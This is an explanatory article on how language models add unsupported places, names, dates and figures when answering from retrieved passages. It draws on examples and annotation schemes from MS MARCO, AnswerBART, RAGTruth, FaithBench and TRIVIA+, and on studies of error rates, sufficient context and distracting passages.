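# Invented places and figures in answers written from retrieved passages: how they arise and how to detect them

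## Answers written from retrieved passages, and what it means for a passage to support them

A passage-grounded answer is one that a language model writes in its own words from passages retrieved for the question. Search engines, voice assistants and chatbots all produce such answers, and researchers usually call the technique retrieval-augmented generation. It is meant to base the model's answers on text that a reader can check. The model can still add a place, name, date or figure that the passages do not support, and the invented detail reads as smoothly as the rest of the sentence.

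Given a query, a retriever searches a large collection of text, divided into short passages, and returns the ones that seem most relevant. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, the pipeline that the organisers of an annual evaluation at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) offered to participating teams. Two retrieval models each pick 1,000 passages, one by matching weighted words and the other by comparing numerical vectors that represent the meaning of a text. A formula merges the two lists by rank, further models reorder the result, and the top 100 passages go to the model that writes the answer. That model can write at most 400 words and must cite, for each sentence, the passages that are supposed to support it.

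A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) express each step as a draw from the distribution $p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, r)$, where $x$ is the question, $r$ the retrieved passages and $y_{<t}$ the tokens written so far. The passages change how likely each next token is, but they rule none out. What the model learned in training also affects these probabilities, and the formula doesn't show whether a given word came from the passages or from training.

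Extractive systems avoid this problem by copying their answers from the passage. Peshterliev, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Conversational Answer Generation and Factuality for Reading Comprehension Question-Answering*, give the example of a question about the number of terminals at JFK airport. An extractive system returns "six terminals", while a generative one writes "There are six terminals at the JFK airport." The extractive system may pick the wrong words, but it cannot return a word that the passage lacks. A generative system doesn't have that guarantee, but its answer makes sense when read aloud.

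### MS MARCO

Much of the evidence on invented details rests on one Microsoft dataset, *MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016). Its 1,010,916 anonymised questions come from the logs of the Bing search engine. For each question, Bing retrieved about ten passages from the web. Human editors read them, marked the passages they used, and wrote an answer using only information from those passages. If no passage contained the answer, the editors marked the question as unanswerable, and the right response for a system became "No Answer Present". This response is an abstention, meaning that the system reports that the passages do not answer the question.

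Many of the editors' answers were too terse to stand alone, so a second editor reviewed some of them. This editor rewrote answers that had poor grammar, copied a passage too closely, or couldn't be understood without the question. For the query "tablespoon in cup", the second editor changed "16" to "There are 16 tablespoons in a cup." The dataset has 182,669 rewritten answers. Microsoft described the aim as an answer that a smart speaker could read out with no further context.

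The rewriting can introduce invented details because a sentence that stands alone has to name its subject. The name may appear only in the question, often as an abbreviation, and a model that spells it out may get it wrong. Many of the questions also ask for specific details. Bajaj and colleagues report an automatic classification in which 26% ask for a number, 6% for a location and 6% for a person.

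Microsoft closed the question-answering competitions on this data in October 2020, but researchers still use it. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) drew on it for the question-answering part of *RAGTruth*, their corpus of labelled model answers, keeping only questions about daily life and three passages for each. The TREC evaluation uses a much larger descendant, MS MARCO V2.1. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) reports that it holds 113,520,750 web passages and that these were probably in the training data of the models under test. A model may therefore know the content of a passage before the retriever supplies it.

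### AnswerBART and three of its errors

Peshterliev and colleagues at Facebook built AnswerBART, an early model of this kind, by training BART further on MS MARCO. BART is a neural network with one half that reads text and another that writes it. Its developers had trained it to restore damaged text, including text with its parts shuffled. Peshterliev and colleagues saw a resemblance between this task and question answering, where the model more or less rearranges the question and the passages into an answer.

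The model's input is a single string containing a marker for the answer style (extractive or conversational), the question, and the numbered passages, in that order. The style marker let the team train on both the short answers in MS MARCO and the much smaller set of full-sentence answers. The output is also a single string, with the passage numbers in order of relevance followed by the answer. The team discarded the ranking, but writing it first allows the model to focus on the passages most likely to help. If the passages contain no answer, the model should write "No Answer Present". It generates this phrase word by word, like any other answer, and no separate component decides when to abstain. The team also tried adding a mechanism for copying words directly from the input, but it made no significant difference, which they attribute to the model already being good at copying.

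Only 3 to 4% of AnswerBART's answers lacked support in the passages, according to an automatic check by Peshterliev and colleagues. Three of the failures make useful test cases because the team published the passage, the human reference answer and the model's output for each.

| Question | Relevant content of the passage | Reference answer | AnswerBART's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "what airlines fly to flagstaff flg" | One commercial airline, US Airway Express, serves Flagstaff, and only from Phoenix | US Airway Express | "US Airway Express flies to Flagstaff, Florida" |
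| "cost of parking at bna airport" | A parking company serving Nashville International Airport charges $10.50 a day; valet parking on the airport's own site costs $24.00 | $10.50 a day | "The cost of parking at Baltimore-Washington International Airport is $10.50 per day." |
| "salad from mcdonalds calories" | Super-size fries have 486 calories, regular fries 206, and a chicken salad without dressing 222 | 222, for a chicken salad without dressing | "There are 206 calories in a salad from McDonald's." |

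Flagstaff is in Arizona, and BNA is the code for Nashville's airport. In both answers, the model gets the main fact right but makes a mistake when elaborating on a place. The salad answer instead misattributes a figure. The passage contains the salad, McDonald's and the number 206, but 206 is the figure for the fries. A reader who only checks that "206" appears in the passage will miss the error.

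These cases come from a 2021 model, so they illustrate kinds of error but do not show how often those errors occur in current systems. For each question, the published table includes only the passage with the answer, while AnswerBART normally received ten passages. Peshterliev and colleagues do not specify which input produced these answers, so another passage could conceivably have contributed the word "Florida".

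### Support and truth

An answer is supported if the passages contain it or if it follows from them, whether or not it is true. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, use "faithfulness" for agreement with the source text and "factuality" for agreement with the facts. Usage varies, though, and "factuality" in the title of the AnswerBART paper means agreement with the passages.

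If AnswerBART had written "Flagstaff, Arizona", the answer would be true, but the published passage doesn't contain the word "Arizona" or otherwise state where Flagstaff is. On a strict reading, "Arizona" is as unsupported as "Florida", and a reader needs outside knowledge to tell which is right. An answer can also be supported but out of date. The passage fully supports the reference answer to the same question, that US Airway Express flies to Flagstaff, but the US Airways name disappeared in 2015 after the merger with American Airlines.

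Support does not guarantee a useful answer. When asked where neon occurs in nature, AnswerBART wrote that it occurs only as a gas. The passage supports this, but the question was about a place, and the reference answer is the Earth's atmosphere.

Researchers disagree about whether a true but unsupported detail is an error. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that it is not, and that finding false claims matters more than finding unsupported ones. They had small language models answer questions from retrieved passages, split the answers into single claims, and labelled each claim as true or false and as supported or unsupported. For one model, Llama 3B Instruct, 91% of the claims were true but only 37% had support in the passages, so more than half must have been true and unsupported. They had prompted the model to take half of its details from its own knowledge, so this share is useless as an estimate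 for ordinary systems, but it does show how large the gap between truth and support can be.

Niu and colleagues took the opposite course in RAGTruth. Their annotators marked any detail missing from the passages, such as the name of a local officer, as a hallucination (the field's usual word for invented content), even if it might be true. Niu and colleagues give two reasons for this rule: models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because their stored knowledge goes out of date, and the builders of retrieval systems usually instruct the model to add no facts without a reference. The annotators also tagged the details that might be true. These make up 846 of the 2,927 marked stretches of text in the question-answering part of the corpus, so excusing all true additions might remove as many as 29% of the marks.

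Peshterliev and colleagues add that a user may reject even a correct answer if the passage offers no evidence for it. This seems the stronger position wherever a system presents its passages as the basis of the answer. A judge can settle support by reading the passages, but truth requires a further search. *Listen to the Context* (2025), a study of answers to climate questions, checks support and truth in almost the same way. In both cases a model compares each claim in the answer with evidence. The main difference is that the evidence comes from the passages behind the answer when checking support, and from a wider knowledge base when checking truth. It is sensible to mark support first and note possible truth separately, as the RAGTruth annotators did.

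### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

The phrase "follows from the passages" needs a tighter definition, which research on inference between sentences supplies. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, gave people a sentence, the premise, and asked them to write three others. Whenever the premise is true, the first had to be true (entailment), the second had to be false (contradiction), and the third could be either (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, had earlier illustrated these relations with the caption "Two dogs are running through a field". It entails that there are animals outdoors, contradicts the statement that the pets are sitting on a couch, and is neutral towards the statement that some puppies are running to catch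 a stick.

An entailment test takes the passage as the premise and the answer as the sentence to be tested. The passage supports the answer if it entails it. If the two conflict, the verdict is contradiction. A neutral verdict indicates that the answer adds a detail the passage gives no information about. The test must run from passage to answer, because an answer rarely entails everything in the passage.

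This kind of entailment is looser than logical entailment. Under both sets of instructions, people were to rely on the given sentence and on "what you know about the world". Some outside knowledge is unavoidable. Even the reference answer about parking depends on it, because the passage contains the name of Nashville's airport but not the code BNA. But allowing outside knowledge makes "Flagstaff, Arizona" harder to judge. A judge who knows that Phoenix and Flagstaff are both in Arizona might accept the state as obvious, while a stricter one would mark it as unsupported. The same knowledge changes the verdict on "Florida" from neutral to contradiction.

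It can also be hard to tell whether two sentences are about the same thing. Bowman and colleagues compare "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" with "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". The sentences contradict each other if there was one boat, but are neutral if there may have been two. The parking answer has the same ambiguity. A price of $10.50 in Nashville does not exclude the same price in Baltimore, so on a literal reading the passage leaves the claim about Baltimore open. The passage and the answer conflict once the judge assumes that the answer is about the airport in the question.

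Bowman and colleagues reduced the problem by having people write all three sentences about a single photograph. Annotators still agreed least on the neutral label. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.60 for neutral, 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. When an answer is written from a passage, the question can serve the same purpose as the photograph, because it fixes what the answer is about. The entailment model that Peshterliev and colleagues used labelled the Flagstaff, parking and salad answers as contradictions.

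One label for a whole sentence still doesn't show which part of it failed, so the TREC assessors use a middle grade. A sentence has full support if the cited passage backs all of its information, partial support if it backs only some, and no support if it backs none. Upadhyay and colleagues give the example of a sentence that describes Jackie Robinson breaking racial barriers and calls racial inequality a continuing concern. The cited passage covers Robinson's entry into baseball, so the sentence gets partial support. AnswerBART's parking answer, which has the correct price but the wrong airport, would probably get the same grade.

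## Marking an answer by hand: the kinds of invented detail and how common they are

A grade of partial support shows that part of a sentence has failed, but someone still has to find which part. Doing so by hand takes four steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims, so that each can be right or wrong on its own.
2. For every claim, find the passage sentence that comes closest to it.
3. Mark the span, meaning the exact stretch of words in the answer that the passages do not support.
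4. Name the kind of error.

*ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar procedure to about 12,000 sentences from model answers. For each sentence, the annotators looked up the matching fragment of a reference document, chose an error type and wrote a correction. Doing this by hand typically takes one person 20 minutes per answer, so GPT-4 drafted the labels and people checked and refined them.

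Writing a correction helps with the last two steps. One answer in ANAH credits the Persian mathematician Omar Khayyam with a book called "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle". The reference document lists a work called "On the division of a quadrant of a circle", so the correction replaces the title. The wrong title is a conflict, an invented detail that the passage contradicts. The same answer says Khayyam helped develop the decimal system. This is an unsupported addition, which the passage neither confirms nor rules out, so the correction deletes it. Conflicts usually need replacing, and unsupported additions usually need deleting. The smallest edit that makes the sentence supported shows where the span begins and ends.

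### Three worked examples

AnswerBART's answer "US Airway Express flies to Flagstaff, Florida" makes two claims, one about the airline and one about where Flagstaff is. The passage supports the first, since it names US Airway Express as the only commercial airline serving the town, but no sentence places Flagstaff in any state. The annotator therefore marks only the word "Florida" as the span, and deleting it repairs the answer. Judged against the passage alone, "Florida" is an unsupported addition. An annotator who knows where Flagstaff is can add a note that it is also false.

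The parking answer gives a price of $10.50 per day at Baltimore-Washington International Airport. The closest text in the passage is two neighbouring sentences. The first introduces a parking service at Nashville International Airport, and the second gives its daily rate, which matches the price in the answer. The error is a conflict, and its span is "Baltimore-Washington International", which Peshterliev and colleagues also italicised when they published the answer. The price stays unmarked, even though the passage gives no price for Baltimore, because the question was about Nashville's airport and replacing the name corrects the whole sentence.

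The salad answer shows that an answer can be split too finely. The passage supports the claims that McDonald's has a salad and that something there has 206 calories. Only the link between them is wrong, so the claim to check is "the salad has 206 calories". The closest passage sentence gives 222 for a chicken salad without dressing. The span to mark is "206", a misattributed figure. Changing it to 222 still leaves a small fault, because the answer then gives that figure for any McDonald's salad, with or without dressing. A careful correction also specifies a chicken salad without dressing.

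### Recurring forms

Peshterliev and colleagues also examined 100 samples by hand and found two frequent patterns. AnswerBART tended to spell out abbreviations, such as those of states and organisations (for example, "Baltimore-Washington International"), and to add states to the names of cities (for example, "Florida"). Both patterns make a name longer in the answer than in the passage, so any lengthened name is worth checking.

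A substituted name replaces one name with another, as with Khayyam's book. (That example may not come from an answer written from a passage, because ANAH includes answers written without the reference document.) However, a different name doesn't always refer to a different thing. Asked what converts prothrombin to thrombin, a step in blood clotting, AnswerBART named the prothrombinase complex, while the human reference answer was activated Factor X. According to the passage, Factor X does the converting, and the complex is Factor X bound to a second protein that makes it much more active. The passage therefore comes close to supporting the model's answer, but an annotator who compared that answer only with the reference answer would probably mark an error.

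A changed number or range is a value in the answer that differs from the one in the passage. In an example from Niu and colleagues, an answer about preparing for an ultrasound recommends weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures". The passage recommends those weeks for good pictures from a 3D scan, but gives weeks 24 to 30 for the best ones. The annotators marked this as a conflict, but it is also a misattributed figure because both ranges are in the passage.

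Dates can be wrong in the same way. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of labelled summaries, includes a source text in which the actress Sheryl Lee completed the revival of *Twin Peaks* in 2016, with "(2017)" after the title. In the summary, she reprised her role in 2017. The annotators judged this a contradiction because 2017 was the year of release.

An answer can also give a correct figure with an invented year. Gabburo, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Answer Generation using Supervision from Automatic Question Answering Evaluators*, trained a model to write an answer from a few retrieved sentences. One retrieved sentence gave the population of Albany, Minnesota, as 2,662, according to a 2017 census estimate. The model wrote "The population was 2,662 at the 2010 census." Gabburo and colleagues report that 2010 appears in none of the retrieved sentences.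 Anyone who checks only the population figure will accept this answer.

Sometimes the answer supplies a figure where the passage gives none. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 labelled answers, and includes the guidelines for its annotators. One example in the guidelines concerns an Olympic water polo match. The source text breaks off after reporting that the American team scored on 3 of its extra-player shots, and the answer completes the sentence with "3 of their 5 attempts". The source doesn't give the number of attempts, though the digit 5 appears in the final score of 5-4.

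### Comparing the labelling schemes

Many researchers call conflicts intrinsic hallucinations and unsupported additions extrinsic ones, but they draw the line in different places. Chen and colleagues count anything the passages cannot verify as extrinsic. Bao and colleagues count such an addition only if it is also not factual. They call an addition "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports it, and "questionable" if people may disagree about whether it is an error. A true addition can therefore be extrinsic only under Chen and colleagues' definition, so counts of "extrinsic" errors from different studies may not be comparable.

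In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues divide both conflicts and additions into evident and subtle ones, which gives four types. An evident conflict is easy to verify, such as a wrong number or a misspelt name. A subtle conflict changes the meaning by using a word with different implications. In one example, the source describes trademarks that are "immoral", "scandalous" or "disparaging", and the model replaces "disparaging" with "disqualified". An evident addition is a fabricated detail, while a subtle addition is an inference, insight or sentiment that goes beyond the source.

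The line between evident and subtle is hard to apply to places and figures. In one published example of a subtle addition, a model describing a restaurant writes that happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm, but the source contains only a customer's praise for it. Those hours are as specific and as unsupported as "Florida". For invented details, distinguishing conflict from addition is more useful than grading severity.

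In TRIVIA+, annotators gave each sentence of an answer one of four labels: Supported, Contradicted, Not Mentioned or Supplementary. Supplementary is for text that does not bear on the question, such as a remark that the answer reflects the model's understanding of the article. If several labels fit equally well, Contradicted takes priority over all the others, and Not Mentioned over Supported. The strictest sentence label determines the verdict on the whole answer.

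Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a three-sentence answer about the Battle of Gettysburg. The second sentence correctly gives the location but adds that the battle "resulted in over 50,000 casualties", a number missing from the source. The sentence is labelled Not Mentioned, so the whole answer counts as unfaithful, even though the source supports everything else in it. This strict rule suits a yes-or-no verdict on an answer, but readers need the unsupported span marked to see what to remove.

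The table below applies each scheme's definitions to the same details. Only the TRIVIA+ label for Gettysburg is a published one.

| Detail in the answer | Bao and colleagues | Niu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore-Washington in place of Nashville | Intrinsic | Evident conflict | Contradicted |
| 206 calories for the salad | Intrinsic | Evident conflict | Contradicted |
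| "Flagstaff, Florida" | Extrinsic | Evident addition | Not Mentioned |
| "Flagstaff, Arizona" | Benign | Addition, tagged as possibly true | Not Mentioned |
| Over 50,000 casualties at Gettysburg | Benign, if the annotator accepts the figure | Addition, tagged as possibly true | Not Mentioned |

The schemes largely agree on conflicts. Most of the disagreement concerns additions that happen to be true.

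### True additions and harmless inferences

"Flagstaff, Arizona" resembles an example from Bao and colleagues, in which the passage has "President Biden" and the summary has "Joe Biden". They call this benign because most readers know the president's first name. Under the stricter TRIVIA+ guidelines, annotators may look up general terms and concepts, but not facts about specific events, dates or persons. If an article mentions only "Docter", an answer that describes Pete Docter as Pixar's chief creative officer gets the label Not Mentioned. The guidelines do not list places, but "Arizona" is the same kind of fact.

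Another reason to mark support first and note possible truth separately is that an annotator who accepts "Arizona" would have to apply outside knowledge to every other place, date and job title in the answer. The verdict would then depend on what each annotator happened to know. There is still a reasonable case for accepting "Arizona", because it misleads nobody and a report full of harmless marks could make the serious ones hard to find.

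RAGTruth's annotators added the tag "implicit true" to marked details that might be true, so users of the corpus can decide whether to count them as errors. This decision matters most for question answering, where 29% of marked spans carry the tag, compared with about 10% in descriptions of businesses and 8% in news summaries. In question answering, the tag covers 37% of GPT-3.5's marked spans but only 25% of Llama-2-7B's, so leaving out tagged spans would reduce GPT-3.5's error count by a larger proportion.

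Inferences need a different test, because some of them follow from the passage. It helps to ask whether the inference could be false while the passage is true. The TRIVIA+ guidelines accept paraphrases, calculated numbers and conclusions reached by reasoning from the article. If the article says a company will "pick, pack, ship, and provide customer service" for products, an answer that it handles fulfilment logistics is Supported, because that work includes logistics. Niu and colleagues give an example in which a recipe calls for onions and the model writes "cooked onions". They treat "cooked" as a subtle addition. The answer could be false even if the recipe is accurate, because the onions could be raw.

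Even experts apply this test unevenly. Bao and colleagues report a summary that calls *Finding Dory* a film, although the source mentions only its directors and screenwriters. The annotators labelled this addition benign. Another source reports 77,984 confirmed cases across China and other countries in February 2020, and the summary adds that these were cases of "the disease". The annotators labelled this addition extrinsic, the class for unwanted additions, although most readers would make both inferences without hesitation.

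RAGTruth has a similar inconsistency. Its definition of a subtle addition includes "inferred details", but when Niu and colleagues prompted models to detect errors, their instructions exempted anything "inferred from" the passages. A detector that correctly follows those instructions may therefore disagree with the human labels.

### Error rates in RAGTruth

For the question-answering part of RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues gave 989 questions, each with three passages, to six models from 2023. They instructed the models to answer strictly from the passages, and to reply with a fixed sentence if the passages lacked the necessary information. The resulting 5,934 answers averaged 119 words. Two annotators marked each answer independently, and a third reviewed it if their marks differed considerably. The two agreed more often on whether an answer contained an error than on exactly which words were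 wrong.

The annotators found at least one unsupported span in 1,724 answers, or 29.1%. The models differed greatly:

| Model | Answers with a marked span (of 989) | Share | Marked spans | Spans per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48 | 4.9% | 51 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 75 | 7.6% | 89 | 0.12 |
| Llama-2-70B | 320 | 32.4% | 529 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 378 | 38.2% | 594 | 0.59 |
| Llama-2-13B | 399 | 40.3% | 654 | 0.48 |
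| Llama-2-7B | 510 | 51.6% | 1,010 | 0.59 |

(The published counts for the individual models add up to 1,730 answers, six more than the published total.)

Answer length accounts for part of the difference. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had the same number of marked spans per 100 words, but Llama's answers were longer, and a longer answer is more likely to contain at least one. Comparing the models only by the share of answers with a marked span makes Llama look more error-prone per word than it was.

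Additions were much more common than conflicts in RAGTruth, particularly in question answering. Ji and colleagues found the same tendency in ANAH. In English answers that GPT-3.5 wrote with a reference document, 5.5% of sentences were unverifiable and 3.4% contradicted the document. An annotator who looks only for contradictions will therefore miss many errors, and in RAGTruth most of them.

The RAGTruth rates are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and Niu and colleagues kept the questions and passages simple to make annotation easier. In TRIVIA+, 18.4% of the answers from a large commercial model from 2024 were unfaithful. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because Chen and colleagues selected questions on which this model's answer shared few words with the reference answer in order to collect more errors.

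### Error rates for newer models

Several benchmarks cover newer models, but they do not measure the same thing. In Google's FACTS Grounding test, a model answers a request from a supplied document. In the original version, Google DeepMind (2024) required each answer to be comprehensive and fully attributable to the document. Three models from different companies judged the answers, to limit any bias towards answers from a judge's own family. In December 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard* reported grounding scores of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude 4.5 Opus. An answer can also fail by leaving out something the user asked for, so the remaining 26 to 38% is not a rate of invention.

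The leaderboard's overall score is even less suitable for this purpose because it averages grounding with tests of image understanding, stored knowledge and web search. Gemini 3 Pro ranks first overall but scores about five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro on grounding.

Vectara, which sells retrieval systems, publishes a leaderboard that comes closer to a rate of invention. Models summarise supplied articles, and Vectara uses its own detector to estimate how many summaries contain unsupported content. The company replaced its earlier test set with a larger, harder one to challenge models such as GPT-5. According to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the new set has more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* lists several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, that still had no result on the new set in May 2026.

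Rates from this leaderboard are not comparable with those from RAGTruth. The RAGTruth models answered everyday questions from three short passages, while the leaderboard's models summarise articles that can be as long as a short book. People marked the errors in RAGTruth, whereas Vectara uses an automatic detector that makes mistakes. CodingFleet also lists the Omniscience Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which rewards correct answers to factual questions and does not penalise a model for declining to answer. The index tests factual recall and whether a model declines when it should, so its "hallucination rate" does not measure the rate of unsupported details in answers written from passages.

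Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, is the most direct test of invented figures. Each of its 204 questions asks for a metric that the target document does not contain, and the model's input also includes long stretches of other text. A model succeeds if it does not fabricate evidence for the missing metric. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its result is hard to compare with the others.

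## Checking whether the passage can answer the question

A retrieved passage often doesn't contain the answer to the question, although marking errors against it assumes that it does. A retriever returns its best matches even when the collection holds no answer. These are then usually loosely related passages that share the question's topic or words.

Such a passage is riskier than an obviously irrelevant one. If a question about parking in Nashville brings back a recipe, the recipe has no parking price for the model to copy. A page about another car park near the same airport has a price in dollars per day, next to most of the words in the question, and the model can easily attach it to the wrong car park. Searching the passage for the number won't reveal the error, because the number is there, as with the 206 calories in the salad answer. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues,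 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Cuconasu and others in which related passages without the answer lowered the quality of answers, while random passages did not.

The same thing can happen with facts about people. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce a False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) describes how a court in Aachen ordered Google on 24 September 2026 to stop spreading three versions of an AI-written search answer about a local doctor. The doctor had left his post as chief physician in June. When people searched for the reason, the answer accused him of a serious crime, using true facts about a different man.

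### The price of parking at BNA

The passage AnswerBART used for its parking answer is an advertisement for Executive Travel & Parking, which calls itself the first valet parking service for Nashville International Airport. The company gives its rate as $10.50 a day and compares this with $24.00 for valet parking "onsite", which implies that it keeps its customers' cars somewhere else.

The question was "cost of parking at bna airport". The passage answers it for a traveller who would use any car park that serves the airport ($10.50) or who wants a valet at the airport itself ($24.00). But many people who type this query probably want the price of self-parking in the airport's own garages, which the passage doesn't include. It also doesn't date either price.

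The human editor still wrote that parking at BNA costs $10.50 per day. The reference answer thus presents one company's rate as the airport's price, which is a mild misattribution. AnswerBART made the same mistake and also named the wrong airport. Correcting the airport's name removes the conflict and makes the answer agree with the reference, but a full correction would also say whose price it is, for example "$10.50 a day with an off-site company".

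Comparing the answer with the reference answer would not reveal this fault, because the reference has it too. In MS MARCO, a reference answer shows that an editor thought the passages were good enough to answer the question. One case can't show how often the editors were too generous, but it is a reason to read the passage before trusting the reference.

### AnswerBART with better and worse passages

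Peshterliev and colleagues tested how much the input matters by running the smaller version of AnswerBART on different selections of text. They used an entailment model to measure the share of answers that a supplied passage entails, and the share in which the answer and the human reference entail each other, so that neither says anything the other doesn't.

| What the model received | Entailed by a passage | Equivalent to the reference |
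|---|---|---|
| The correct passage only | 94.6% | 64.7% |
| The top-ranked passage only | 90.3% | 42.7% |
| The top five passages | 96.2% | 46.1% |
| The top ten passages | 96.7% | 46.1% |
| A short extracted answer, without its passage | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The top-ranked passage is sometimes the wrong one, which explains the lower figures in the second row. Support falls by only 4 points, but agreement with the reference falls by 22. With a poor passage, the model usually still wrote something that the passage supported, and it was often not the answer that the human editor gave. (Some of these answers may have been acceptable alternatives.)

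The last row comes from a different set-up, in which a second model picked the short answer out of the passage and AnswerBART received only that answer and the question. For "albany mn population", it had to write a full sentence around "2,662" without the rest of the passage. More than a quarter of the sentences written this way lacked support. When the team instead marked the short answer inside the full passage, the share of supported sentences returned to 94.4%, so the missing text probably explains most of the fall. A system that trims its passages down to bare facts before the model writes may run the same risk.

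The score is higher with five or ten passages (96 to 97%) than with the correct passage alone, but the scoring rule inflates it. Peshterliev and colleagues counted an answer as supported if any one of the passages entailed it, so each extra passage adds another chance for an unsupported answer to be accepted. Suppose the entailment model wrongly accepts such an answer 5% of the time for each passage, independently of the others. With ten passages, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Mistakes on similar passages are not independent, so the true inflation is smaller.

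An extra passage can also properly entail the answer but be about the wrong thing. For example, a page giving $10.50 as the daily rate at Baltimore's airport would have "supported" AnswerBART's parking answer. AnswerBART's published error rate of 3 to 4% comes from runs with ten passages and is probably too low for both reasons.

### When the passages are sufficient

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a question as having sufficient context if some plausible answer to it exists given the information in the passages. A plausible answer is one of the right type, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can do it before the model writes anything. Passages can be sufficient even if they are factually wrong.

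Joren and colleagues settle several hard cases with small examples:

- **Combining facts.** A judge may combine facts but may not supply a missing link. That Bob's mother was born in New York does not show where Bob was born. It becomes enough if the passages also name her as Alice and state that all of Alice's children were born in New York.
- **An ambiguous question.** Someone asks what sport Mia plays, and the passages mention a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. This is sufficient, because the passages separate the two and answer for each.
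- **An ambiguous passage.** "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille does.

The BNA passage is insufficient by these rules. It distinguishes the off-site company from the on-site valet, as the Mia passages distinguish the two players, but it gives no information for a driver who wants an ordinary garage. The definition's weak point is the word "plausible", because $10.50 is the right type of answer and a lenient judge would accept it, as the MS MARCO editor did.

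To apply the definition at scale, Joren and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions and one worked example. They tested it on 115 human-labelled pairs of question and context, which they had deliberately made hard, often by including text about something named in the question that did not answer it. The model matched the human label on 93% of the pairs. The published precision and recall imply eight mistakes: four contexts wrongly judged able to answer the question and four wrongly judged unable. With so few pairs, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. Without the worked example, the model matched 87% of the labels. Searching the passages for the known correct answer matched only 81%, and is impossible in real use because the correct answer isn't known yet.

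The human labels also show what models from 2024 did when the context was insufficient:

| Model | Wrong | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 27B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |

Here, Joren and colleagues judged whether each answer was true by comparing it with a reference answer. The answers in the "correct" column are therefore true, but the retrieved passages don't support most of them. They came from lucky guesses, partial clues or what the model had learned in training.

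Models also made mistakes on the other half of the same set, where the passages did contain the answer. The share of wrong answers ranged from 3.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 25.4% for Gemma 27B. A sufficiency check can therefore explain some errors and predict others, but the answer still needs checking even when the passage passes.

Supplying passages also made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this drop is the intended effect of retrieval, because the passages answer many of the questions. Joren and colleagues suspect that simply being given some text also makes the models more confident.

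### Distracting passages beside the right one

In practice, the right passage often arrives together with several loosely related ones. Amiraz and colleagues measured how much harm these do. They first gave a model one question $q$ and one irrelevant passage $p$, and told it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect of the passage is the probability that the model fails to do so:

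$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

When a passage doesn't contain the answer, a score near 0 means the model almost certainly abstains, and a score near 1 means it almost certainly answers from the passage anyway. The team called passages scoring above 0.8 hard distractors and those below 0.2 weak distractors. They placed one distractor beside the correct passage and measured how often the model's answer contained the reference answer.

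| Model | Correct passage only | With a hard distractor | With a weak distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 71.5% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 73.9% | 80.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 75.2% | 80.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 73.7% | 80.4% |

Adding one hard distractor lowered the scores of all seven models in the test by about 6 to 11 points, even though the correct passage was still there. The largest model had the smallest drop, 6 points. In one example, the question was which film features the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor described it as a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but Falcon-3-3B gave that film as its answer.

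Better retrieval does not remove the problem. The irrelevant passages that a retriever ranked highest were the most distracting, and adding a second model to rerank the results made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. A good ranker places an irrelevant passage near the top only if it closely resembles an answer, and that resemblance also misleads the model that writes the answer.

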